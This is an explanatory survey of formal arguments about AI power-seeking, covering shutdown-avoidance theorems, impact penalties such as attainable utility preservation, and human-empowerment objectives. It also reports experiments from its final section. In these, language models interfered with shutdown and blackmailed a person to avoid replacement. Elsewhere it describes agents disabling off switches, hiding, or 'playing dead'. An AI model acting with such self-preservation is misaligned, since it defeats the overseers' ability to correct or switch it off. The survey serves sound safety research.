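If one agent can prevent an event, no other agent can ensure it. Suppose agent A has a strategy *a* that prevents an event X, and another agent, B, has a strategy *b* that ensures X. Each strategy works whatever the other agents do, and A can play *a* while B plays *b*. The outcome would then lie both outside X and inside it, which is impossible.

The proof assumes only that the agents choose independently, so that any strategy of one can occur with any strategy of the other. It also implies that two agents can't both control an event, because if A can both ensure and prevent X, then B can do neither.

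This is the law of consistency of powers. In the button example, it implies that the operator loses control of "off" once the agent has an override. The operator would lose the same power if the agent could rule out being off in any other way, such as by running a copy of itself on another computer.

But the theorem only concerns opposite powers. With the override, for example, both parties can ensure "on". An agent can also lose control without anyone else gaining it, as the operator does with "off", or gain control without anyone else losing it. Someone who installs a lamp in a dark cellar and keeps the switch gains control over whether the cellar is lit, which nobody had before.

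In matching pennies, a second player who sees the first player's coin before choosing gains control of the result, yet the first player can still ensure exactly the same events as when the coin was hidden.

The first player's loss appears only when we consider probabilities. Before, they could guarantee a match half the time by tossing the coin, but now they can't guarantee any chance of a match. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a finite game between two players who may randomise, the highest probability of X that one player can guarantee and the highest probability of "not X" that the other can guarantee always add up to 1.

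Guaranteed power over opposite results is therefore zero-sum between two agents. By this standard, even the lamp takes some power from the other person, who can no longer guarantee that the cellar will be dark. Whether that loss matters depends on whether they wanted it dark.

### A group that orders pizza

Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza. Everyone prefers mushrooms and green peppers, but if anyone suggested something else, the others would defer. Each could get any pizza with certainty, so each has absolute power over the order.

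A two-person version shows why this doesn't contradict the theorem. Ann and Ben can each defer, insist on ham, or insist on olives. If both defer, they get mushrooms and peppers. If they insist on different toppings, they get no pizza.

| | Ben defers | Ben insists on ham | Ben insists on olives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann defers** | mushrooms and peppers | ham | olives |
| **Ann insists on ham** | ham | ham | no pizza |
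| **Ann insists on olives** | olives | no pizza | olives |

Both would in fact defer. If we hold Ben's behaviour fixed, only the first column remains, and Ann can get any of the three pizzas. If we hold Ann's behaviour fixed, only the first row remains, and Ben can also get any of the three.

The result changes if we let the other person's behaviour vary. Ann can't ensure a ham pizza, because Ben might insist on olives, but she can prevent one by insisting on olives herself. Ben is in the same position, so each can prevent a ham pizza but neither can ensure one. The same is true of "off" when the agent has an override.

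Because Tarsney models other agents' behavior as chance, what each agent can do depends on how the others are actually disposed to behave. Two people can therefore both have absolute power in this sense without both being able to use it. Once Ann insists on ham, for example, Ben can only get ham or nothing. Tarsney finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. An agent that seeks power will then also seek, to some extent, to disempower others.

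The same distinction applies to an AI agent that could override its off button but never would. The operator controls nothing in the strict sense, but has full power over the button if we hold the agent's behaviour fixed. The operator could lose that power if the agent's goals changed, even if the button stayed the same. A binding commitment would remove this risk. If Ben could bind himself to defer, the other two columns would disappear, and Ann could ensure any of the three pizzas whatever Ben did.

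Agents also need to share a world for their powers to conflict. *Lower stakes alignment scenario*, a post on TurnTrout, considers an AI system that optimises one half of a universe while all the humans are in the other. It argues that such a system would have no instrumental reason to seek power over the humans, although getting it to do good things with its own half would still be hard.

### A human and an AI system on a grid

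Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured how the POWER of two agents is related in small simulated worlds. Agent H represents a human and Agent A a powerful AI system. Each occupies a cell of a grid and moves from cell to cell. The experiment has four steps:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent.
2. Let H learn the best policy for its reward function while A moves at random.
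3. Fix H's policy, and let A learn the best policy for its own reward function given how H behaves.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and average how well each agent does from every combination of positions.

The order reflects an assumption that AI systems will learn so much faster than people that people will seem static. H's POWER is therefore what H gets from habits it formed before A had learned anything, not the best H could do in A's presence.

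The experimenters varied how closely the agents' goals matched by changing the correlation between their rewards. At a correlation of 1, the agents always have the same reward function, and at 0, their reward functions are independent. At 0.3, they have the same reward function in 30% of draws and independent ones in the rest.

A three-by-three grid has 81 combinations of positions for the two agents. When the agents have the same goals, their POWER is equal in every combination, and both have slightly more with H in a corner and A in the centre (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), because A makes better use of the central cell. When the goals are independent, H tends to have less POWER where A has more options, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5. This correlation rises to zero only when the correlation between their rewards reaches about 0.2.

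Harris and simonsdsuo also used a maze of 31 cells, with independent goals throughout. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Stopping the agents from sharing a cell reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents. They get in each other's way when they are close together, so both have more POWER when they keep apart. The same rule increases the conflict between far-sighted agents, because A has the most POWER when H is in a certain dead-end corridor and A is close enough to trap it there. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

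Harris and simonsdsuo conclude that agents with unrelated goals tend to end up competing, which they call instrumental misalignment by default. But the first column of the table is weak evidence for this. Agents that can share a cell can't obstruct each other. A's position still affects H because the experiment assigns a separate reward to each pair of positions, so whenever A moves, the rewards within H's reach change.

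Each agent therefore cares as much about the other's position as about its own. If each cared only about its own position, neither could affect the other's POWER in these versions, and the correlation would be zero. The blocked corridor is better evidence of rivalry, because A gains there by physically limiting what H can do.

Harris and simonsdsuo acknowledge that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They drew all rewards from a uniform distribution, and in early tests the results depended strongly on how A behaved while H was learning. Because H never adapts to A, the model can't represent two opponents who respond to each other, such as chess players of similar strength. A also knows H's policy perfectly, so the model leaves out conflicts that arise when agents with the same goal don't trust each other.

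The correlations can also mislead. A's and H's rewards can be highly correlated even if the states that are best for A, which A would head for, are among the worst for H. The correlation between the agents' POWER gives equal weight to every combination of positions, including those the agents would rarely reach.

### Limiting changes in the agent's own power

Designers could respond to the possibility of rivalry by discouraging an AI system from changing how much power it has. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a method of this kind called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It is meant for agents whose designers may have given them the wrong reward function and may want to correct it later. The agent receives a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue a set of other, auxiliary goals:

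PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

- Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s*.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- R is the reward for the agent's assigned task.
- λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the exits example, suppose the agent can also wait in the hall, and the auxiliary goals are to be in A, B, C or D, with a reward of 1 per step and γ at 0.9. As calculated earlier, each goal is worth 8.1 to an agent that sets off at once, so it is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 to one that waits a step first. Compared with waiting, going left reduces the value of three goals to zero and raises the fourth from 7.29 to 8.1. Going right reduces one to zero and raises the other three by the same amount. The table gives the penalty divided by the total value of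 waiting.

| Action | Gains and losses count | Only losses count |
|---|---|---|
| go left | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| go right | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts only losses. It measures how much less reachable an agent's actions make each possible state. Turner and colleagues show that it is a special case of AUP. In the last column, which also counts only losses, the penalty is the share of final states that the agent can no longer reach.

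Turner and colleagues designed attainable utility preservation (AUP) to penalise gains in an agent's power as well as losses, because of shutdown. Suppose the agent will soon be switched off unless it hides. Hiding increases its ability to pursue almost every goal, so AUP discourages it, but a penalty that counted only losses would not. Penalising gains makes sense if an agent's gain is likely to be someone else's loss, as it is here, where people lose the ability to switch the agent off.

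At each step, AUP compares acting with doing nothing at that step, because two other comparisons would give the agent unwanted incentives. If we compare the present state with the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If we compare it with what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

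Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, usually with 30 auxiliary reward functions drawn at random. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without causing a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off switch
- blocking a pallet that is on its way to a person

In the fifth task, the agent had to rescue a vase and not put it back in danger afterwards. Turner and colleagues found that AUP agents could complete their tasks while avoiding side effects that nobody had specified. Even five random auxiliary goals were enough, which suggests that an action that ruins one goal usually affects many others.

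However, an AUP agent that learned by trial and error, without a model of its environment, failed the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, with γ at 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. The penalty would be 250 if the agent compared disabling the switch with being off. Turner and colleagues suggest using a model to compare what happens over several steps.

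The weight λ is also hard to set. If it is too low, side effects return. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and all the agent's other opportunities, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the weight while the system runs and gives a statistical guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee still allows some bad outcomes, so it is less useful where a single one would be a disaster.

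In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reports that AUP also works in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die. But Turner does not claim to have a method that reliably prevents AI systems from seeking power.

AUP and relative reachability both measure what the agent can do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that neither measures what people can do. For example, a robot that has a key loses almost nothing by locking a door, even if someone without a key is on the other side.

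The choice of auxiliary goals causes further problems. A random reward function is as likely to reward a floor covered in paint as a clean one, so the agent may protect options that nobody values. It may also avoid changes people want. AUP would discourage a robot from building a bridge, even if that was its task, because the bridge would affect how well the robot could pursue many other goals.

### Maintaining or increasing human power

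People can also lose power without any AI system gaining it. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this can happen even if AI systems do what people intend, because the systems also influence what people intend. A system that recommends actions may gradually narrow the range of actions a person considers. In simulations, Mitelut and colleagues found that an AI system could change people's values drastically even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. They conclude that preserving human agency has to be a separate objective.

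Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, make human power the objective itself. Their robot doesn't try to find out what a person wants. It considers many goals that the person might have, each of which is a set of states, and estimates the probability V(g) that the person would achieve goal *g* if they had it. The person's power in bits is

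W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where the sum covers all the possible goals. Someone who can choose any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit, whereas someone who can only choose between two coin tosses over four outcomes has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

Empowerment has the same value whether the noisy switch misfires 11% or 89% of the time, a weakness that Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids. By their measure, a person who uses the switch as labelled has about 0.7 bits of power when it misfires 11% of the time and −5.4 bits when it misfires 89% of the time, because they then rarely get what they want.

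Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. It did this without knowing where the person wanted to go, because an open door lets the person reach more places.

Simple models can predict some behaviour. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B for a person who may want either. If it does A, the person has 0 bits of power. If it offers two unlabelled buttons that decide which task it does, the person has to guess, and their power is −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a fully rational person has 1 bit. The robot therefore has a reason to make commitments, which give people power that doesn't depend on its goodwill.

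Because the objective also takes human error into account, Heitzig and Potham's robot would avoid offering so many options that the person often chose the wrong one, and it would sometimes ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and a wrong confirmation equally often, asking once and starting again whenever the answers differ reduces the chance of ending up with the wrong task to about 1.2%. In the 2026 paper, one confirmation is best for such a person if they are fairly patient. The 2025 paper discounted the delay less heavily and recommended two.

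The choice of possible goals remains a problem. In the earlier example of seven useless toggles, a person with three moves can leave the toggles in 64 positions. If each position counts as a possible goal, the toggles are worth 6 bits. The useful controls lead to only five final situations, worth 2.3 bits, so a robot with this objective would activate the toggles. The 2026 paper by Heitzig and Potham requires only that every state belongs to some goal. A designer could therefore treat all the toggle positions as one goal, but would then be deciding which differences matter to people.

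The robot also has to weigh one person's power against another's. With the parameters in the 2025 experiment, when everyone's options are certain, it prefers the situation with the lowest sum of 1/*n* across people, where *n* is the number of options a person has. If two people have two options each, the sum is 1. If one of them then drops to a single option, the sum stays above 1 however many options the other gains.

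This protection is limited. If three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If one drops to a single option and the others rise to five, the sum falls to 1.4, so the robot would take away one person's last choice. The 2026 paper shows how to strengthen the protection by replacing 1/*n* with 1/*n* to the power ξ. ξ would have to be about 20 to stop gains for a million others from outweighing the loss of one person's last choice.

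Heitzig and Potham describe several other questionable ways a robot might increase human power. It might give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped them coordinate. It might do research whose results only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. They consider it debatable whether this would be a problem if human power also increased. They also call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach, since an inaccurate model of the world could lead the robot to overestimate how much it was helping.

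The objective can also conflict with people's control over the robot itself. Suppose the robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. Destroying the robot would permanently end its help and so reduce people's power over other things. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham show that for most parameter values the robot would disable the destroy button. It would disable the pause button only if it expected people to use the buttons too often or if its help made too large a difference to them, so a more useful robot has more reason to prevent people from switching it off.

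## Do the formal results predict that AI systems will seek power?

A theorem about most reward functions is not yet a forecast about machines. Turner (2022) was willing to take that step, arguing that most goals conflict with ours and that an agent "would very probably resist correction". Turner has since become more cautious, and some philosophers reject the step altogether. The disagreement is less about the proofs than about what else must be true before they tell us anything about AI systems. At a minimum, the argument needs five premises:

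1. Some AI systems will act on goals, and will be competent enough for their goals to make a difference to what they do.
2. Training leaves those goals open enough that we can treat them, at least in part, as a random draw.
3. The systems' situations resemble those in the theorems, where an agent keeps more options by staying on or gaining resources.
4. The power they seek is power over people, and enough of it to be catastrophic.
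5. Developers will not reliably find and remove the tendency before deployment.

Tarsney defends only the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but explains why someone might believe the fourth premise. A very capable system that sought power might succeed, and people's loss of power might itself be a catastrophe. The system might then achieve a final goal that is terrible for people, or it might harm them while seeking power.

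### Goals that fit the training data

Developers don't choose reward functions at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask how much of the theorems still holds once training has ruled out some goals. They define the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training.

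One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit everything the agent did. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Now suppose the agent is in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others don't. It never visited the states ahead of it in training, so Krakovna and Kramar rearrange the rewards of those states and treat the result as another compatible goal. Let *r* be the reward for shutdown, which the agent receives only once. Let *q* be the reward for some other new state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and let *V* be the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. Rewards are never negative. The proof then has three steps:

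1. If shutting down is optimal, *r* is at least *q* × *V*.
2. For a patient enough agent, *V* is greater than 1, so *r* is greater than *q* (leaving aside the case where both are zero).
3. Swap the two rewards. Returning to the other state is now worth *r* × *V* and shutting down is worth only *q*, so shutting down is no longer optimal.

If there are *n* such states, there are *n* different swaps, so for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least *n* others favour avoiding it. An agent whose goal is drawn uniformly at random from the set therefore avoids shutdown with probability at least *n*/(*n* + 1). The agent doesn't have to be extremely patient. With γ at 0.9, a state where it can stay forever counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps.

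Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are non-negative, the discount rate is high, and the agent can't return from the new state to any state it saw in training. They describe these assumptions as simplifying and ask for work on relaxing them.

Because rewards are assumed to be non-negative, staying on never reduces the agent's total reward. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, mention an earlier model in which every reward is negative except for a zero at shutdown, so the best policy is to shut down as soon as possible.

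The rearranging step also seems to require that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training, a condition that isn't on the list. If it could have entered the new area but never did, its behaviour is evidence about how much it values what is there. Moving a large reward into that area might then produce a goal that no longer fits the training data.

The assumption that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the compatible set is a bigger problem. One of the rearranged goals is to reach the coin in every level the agent has seen, and a particular patch of wall in the levels it hasn't. That goal is in the compatible set, but the CoinRun agent instead carried one of two simple goals over to the new levels. CoinRun is good evidence that training can leave more than one goal open, but it gives no reason to think those goals are all equally likely.

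Suppose training makes each compatible goal that favours shutdown *k* times as likely as each of its rearrangements. The guarantee then falls from *n*/(*n* + 1) to *n*/(*n* + *k*). With 99 states to return to, it is 99% when *k* is 1 and about 9% when *k* is 1,000. The structure of the environment determines *n*, but *k* depends on how training works and can't be derived from a theorem about MDPs.

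Thorstad makes the same point with a moral example, assigning a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Someone with those values swapped would prefer to rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad is lucky not to have that preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements of the values that favour crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

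Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. One agent that learned to open chests with keys later hoarded keys and ignored the chests, and another that learned to harvest trees deforested its surroundings. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad thinks a system trained on text about nearly everything is much less likely to go wrong this way. As an illustration, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

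The refusal is some evidence that language models understand what a crude instruction leaves out, but weaker evidence about what a capable agent would do. Thorstad also points out that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to say so.

### What random goals would favour

Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument but finds that much less follows from it than Bostrom supposed. Gallow's imaginary agent, Sia, assigns a value to every way the world could turn out. We know only that each value has the same average, is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it, and is independent of the others. The second condition rules out agents that find nearly every outcome good or nearly every outcome bad, while Tarsney allows such agents.

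Sia's outcomes also include which act she chose. Gallow calls such choices grand-world decisions and argues that real decisions are like this. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi may mind stopping to take over the world, even if it could calculate more digits afterwards.

In any single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, Sia is more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. The table assumes that the values come from a single normal distribution.

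| Act | Probability that Sia chooses it |
|---|---|
| leads to one outcome for certain | 38% |
| leads to one of two outcomes, equally likely | 33% |
| leads to one of four outcomes, equally likely | 29% |

Averaging over several outcomes pulls an act's expected value towards the middle, so the act is less often the best of the three. It is also less often the worst, which is why no act has an advantage when we compare them in pairs. The result is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, but Gallow sees no reason why acquiring resources or improving one's own thinking should do that. An agent that makes itself smarter may find it harder to predict what it will do next.

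Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and can first change her desires in a way that would make her choose *a*. She could end up with *a* and her old desires, *b* and her old desires, or *a* and new desires. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so she keeps her desires two times out of three. This calculation assumes that Sia judges the change by the desires she has before it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

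The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and there are ten prizes in all, she waits on the first day nine times out of ten. Gallow's example of Russian roulette counts against reading this bias as a tendency to seek power. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that kills her with probability 1/6. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Sia is biased towards playing, because more of her possible plans begin that way.

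The effect appears even in a short game. If there are at most two rounds, and Sia picks the best complete plan at the start, she plays the first round about 64% of the time when the values come from a single normal distribution. This figure rises with the number of plans that begin with playing, even though each of those plans leaves more to chance than the safe option does. Replying to comments on a draft, Gallow wrote that the same two opposing biases apply to power-seeking plans, and admitted to having no idea which would be stronger.

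Tarsney's framework gives a different result about survival because Tarsney assumes that an agent that is destroyed gets the same outcome as one that survives but does nothing. In a grand-world decision these are two different outcomes, and Sia may care about the difference. Destruction then has an outcome that survival lacks, so Tarsney's inclusion relation no longer ranks the two. We can still compare them by relabelling outcomes, but that gives a weaker result.

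Gallow finds reasons both for and against expecting Sia to get rid of humanity. People might switch her off, which would end her choices. But other decision-makers also create choices, and a plan to eliminate them would leave a lot to chance because it would depend on how they responded. Even a clear bias toward an act might leave that act unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

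Gallow's results show that ignorance about an agent's goals isn't enough to predict that it will pursue everything on Bostrom's list. They don't show that a real system would be harmless, because Gallow has no probability distribution over the decisions such a system would face.

### From staying on to taking over

According to Thorstad, the case for expecting catastrophe requires much more than a sound argument that most agents would seek power. It requires what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

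This claim is much stronger than saying that power is useful, or even that agents will pursue some of it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals doesn't give up all the others to get something that helps with one.

An AI system can be misaligned, meaning that it has goals we wouldn't want it to have, without causing a catastrophe. For example, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss.

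Thorstad also thinks that the theorems of Turner and colleagues support the wrong premise. They lead to a claim about avoiding shutdown. The usual argument uses this claim later, to answer people who say that we could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over. The claim doesn't explain why a system would try to take over.

This objection is only partly right. Thorstad's version of the shutdown claim applies to agents already pursuing catastrophic goals, but the theorems cover agents with many kinds of goals, including harmless ones. Avoiding shutdown is also a way of taking control from people, as the button example showed. So if the theorems applied to a system that could override its off button, we could predict some loss of human control without assuming that this was the system's goal.

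But losing control of one machine does not necessarily mean that humanity is permanently disempowered. To infer that, we would need to know how far the system would have to go to keep itself running, and what else it cared about. To connect the two, Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An early version of their paper presented a claim about acquiring resources as a theorem.

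Tarsney's results restore part of the argument. Tarsney was responding to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), which raised five challenges to the leading theorems. Tarsney doesn't assume that agents add up discounted rewards or act in an MDP, so the usefulness of power can't be dismissed as a quirk of reinforcement learning. Tarsney's point about the appeal of near-absolute power also bears on how much power agents would seek, and nothing else in the formal work comes closer to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

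Tarsney doesn't restore the link to real systems, because we still have to assume that a system has a decent chance of gaining such power and has something like a random goal. Tarsney also considers agents with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is as likely as an attraction, so allowing for it needn't change whether the agent is more likely to seek power or not. But developers who have trained a system not to seek power do know something about it.

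Tarsney also observes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof of catastrophe, but the 50% estimate itself would have to come from evidence about how training shapes goals.

### Which differences count as different states

In one of Thorstad's objections, the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. The theorems rely on counting states, so if Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour going there. In the exits example, we could add a third door that leads to 96 such states. If all the rewards were independent and uniform, an agent that cared only about its final state would then choose that door for 96% of goals.

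Thorstad thinks this prediction is bad for the argument whether it is right or wrong. If it is right, the shutdown problem has an easy solution. If it is wrong, because a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same, then counting states is a bad way to predict what agents do.

A critic of Turner's had raised a similar problem. Suppose that every state in the exits example also contains a record of all the buttons the agent has pressed, and that the agent always has the same three buttons, even where they do nothing. Two different histories can then never lead to the same state, so the diagram becomes a tree in which every state has three branches. If we draw a reward for each state independently from the same distribution, the agent can expect to do equally well from every state. The left-hand room, the right-hand room and even a shutdown state all have the same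 POWER, so adding a record that nobody reads seems to remove instrumental convergence.

Turner answers that we can't describe the states however we like, because the MDP is determined by the form of the agent's observations, the actions available to it, and how the world works. For example, if the agent's input in Pac-Man is the game screen, that settles how many states count as death by ghost, and we can't choose to count a billion of them.

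Turner also accepts that convergence disappears for most goals in the version with the diary. Most of those goals are bizarre, since they reward the agent for having pressed certain buttons in a certain order. If we consider only goals that ignore the diary, each final state has the same reward however the agent got there, and going right is again optimal for three quarters of goals. The critic replied that the problem doesn't need a literal diary, because a detailed enough description of the physical world might reveal everything the agent had done. The critic suggested that predictions should give more weight to goals that AI systems are more likely to have, such as simple ones.

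Turner's reply answers the objection that the theorems depend on an arbitrary choice by the theorist, because the choice is settled once we know how an agent is built. But it helps less with language-model agents, which Turner and the critic touched on when they discussed a chatbot. The input to such an agent is usually the text so far, including whatever the agent has written, so it is very nearly a record of the agent's actions.

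As long as the input contains the whole record, no state ever repeats, so the agent has no states to return to. This makes *n* zero in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which then gives no prediction. Staying on still leads to more states than shutting down if the record stops when someone switches the system off, but not if we assume the record continues after shutdown.

To predict what these systems will do, we need to know which differences between states matter to their goals, as well as how the states are encoded. Likewise, an agent has 96 reasons to go to Dreamland if it cares which sheep it counts, but only one if it doesn't. Counting can still work for prediction if we count outcomes that the agent is likely to value differently. Which outcomes those are depends on what training does to its goals.

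### Whether good behaviour carries over

Krakovna and Kramar's agent enters a world that has nothing in common with its training. Gunter and colleagues instead consider an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting and whose developers then move it to a slightly different one. In their model, shutdown is a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it has entered.

They first consider agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. To say how similar two settings are, they use a distance between states. For a given action, it combines the difference in immediate reward with the distance between the states that the action may lead to, and it takes the action for which the total is largest:

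d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ { c_R |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c_T W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a)) }

Here R is the reward, P is the distribution over next states, and c_R and c_T are weights that add up to 1. W measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Since W uses the same distance d, two states are close only if what happens after them is also similar.

Suppose that every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most *N* steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so in at most *N* + 1 steps on average, provided that no unsafe state is too similar to a safe one.

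Without the proviso, the result is false. The new setting could contain a state that is almost exactly like being shut down, except that the agent has a tiny chance of leaving it and earns a tiny reward for trying. However similar the two settings are, every nearly optimal agent may then go to that state and never actually be shut down. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead", and note that researchers have seen digital organisms do something similar in simulated evolution experiments.

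They also consider systems whose behaviour is a fixed function of their inputs, such as a language model that has finished training. The setting changes when its inputs shift slightly or the world responds a little differently. Here they ask for the probability that the system eventually shuts down, and show that a small change can't make it drop suddenly. For small enough changes, it falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

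S × (1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

where S is the number of safe states and λ is close to 1 if the system tends to go a long time before it shuts down. With one safe state, the multiplier is 110 when λ is 0.9 and 10,100 when λ is 0.99. A change of size 0.0001 could therefore cost at most about one percentage point in the first case. In the second, the formula allows the whole probability to vanish. The guarantee is weakest for systems that are meant to run for a long time, which are probably the ones that developers would most like to have it for.

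Playing dead doesn't contradict this result, because the nearly optimal agent works out a new policy for the new setting, while the language model keeps the one it has. The comparison also doesn't allow for entirely new states.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems tolerate may be too small to matter in practice, and that an agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first. They also note that giving any system a small chance of shutting down at every step makes it "safe" by their definition, though nobody would regard this as a solution. Still, the results count against a pessimistic reading of the fifth premise, on which good behaviour in testing is no evidence about behaviour in deployment. Nearly every real deployment differs from testing by more than the tiny changes Gunter and colleagues consider but less than Krakovna and Kramar's complete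 change of setting, so neither pair of theorems covers it.

### Turner's second thoughts

Turner now thinks the 2021 paper strongly encourages the mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent is trying to get. The training process uses reward as a signal to adjust a system, and the resulting system may pursue something else, or may not pursue anything very consistently. So even if nearly every reward function has an optimal policy that avoids shutdown, it doesn't follow that training on one of them would produce an agent that avoids shutdown. Turner has added disclaimers to the paper.

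Turner also now agrees with a critic that optimal policies are a misleading place to start. The critic's example was that under the optimal policy for human reproductive success, babies would probably be born already knowing enormous amounts, and we learn nothing from this about how people actually behave. Turner had defended optimal policies as a useful simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow, but later called this a serious error.

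Turner still thinks the theorems may be informative about systems that choose actions for their consequences, such as how many diamonds or paperclips will result. Turner prefers the 2022 results on retargetable agents because they cover learned behaviour as well as optimal policies. Krakovna and Kramar cite Turner's point about reward and avoid the mistake by assuming that the agent learns some goal, which may not be the training reward. That assumption is the first premise of the argument, and it needs its own evidence.

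### What language-model agents have done

Experiments on language models provide some evidence. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple problems to solve on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several leading models of the time sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems. In the worst case, a model did this in 97% of trials despite being instructed not to. The rates varied widely between models and with the wording and placement of the instructions.

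This bears on the first and third premises. The models behaved as if they had a task to complete and treated staying on as a means to completing it, as Bostrom would have predicted. It provides little evidence about the second premise, because the experimenters supplied the goal rather than drawing it at random.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, proposed a less alarming explanation than self-preservation. The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and may have misjudged which was more important. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. This explanation may not fully reassure developers, since real instructions are often ambiguous too.

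*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models in the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that it was about to be replaced and came across damaging private information about the person responsible. Two of the models blackmailed that person to prevent their replacement in 96% of trials, and several others did so in most trials. The scenario was artificial and left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so these figures are not estimates of how often models do this in ordinary use. A model might also have recognised a familiar kind of story and continued it.

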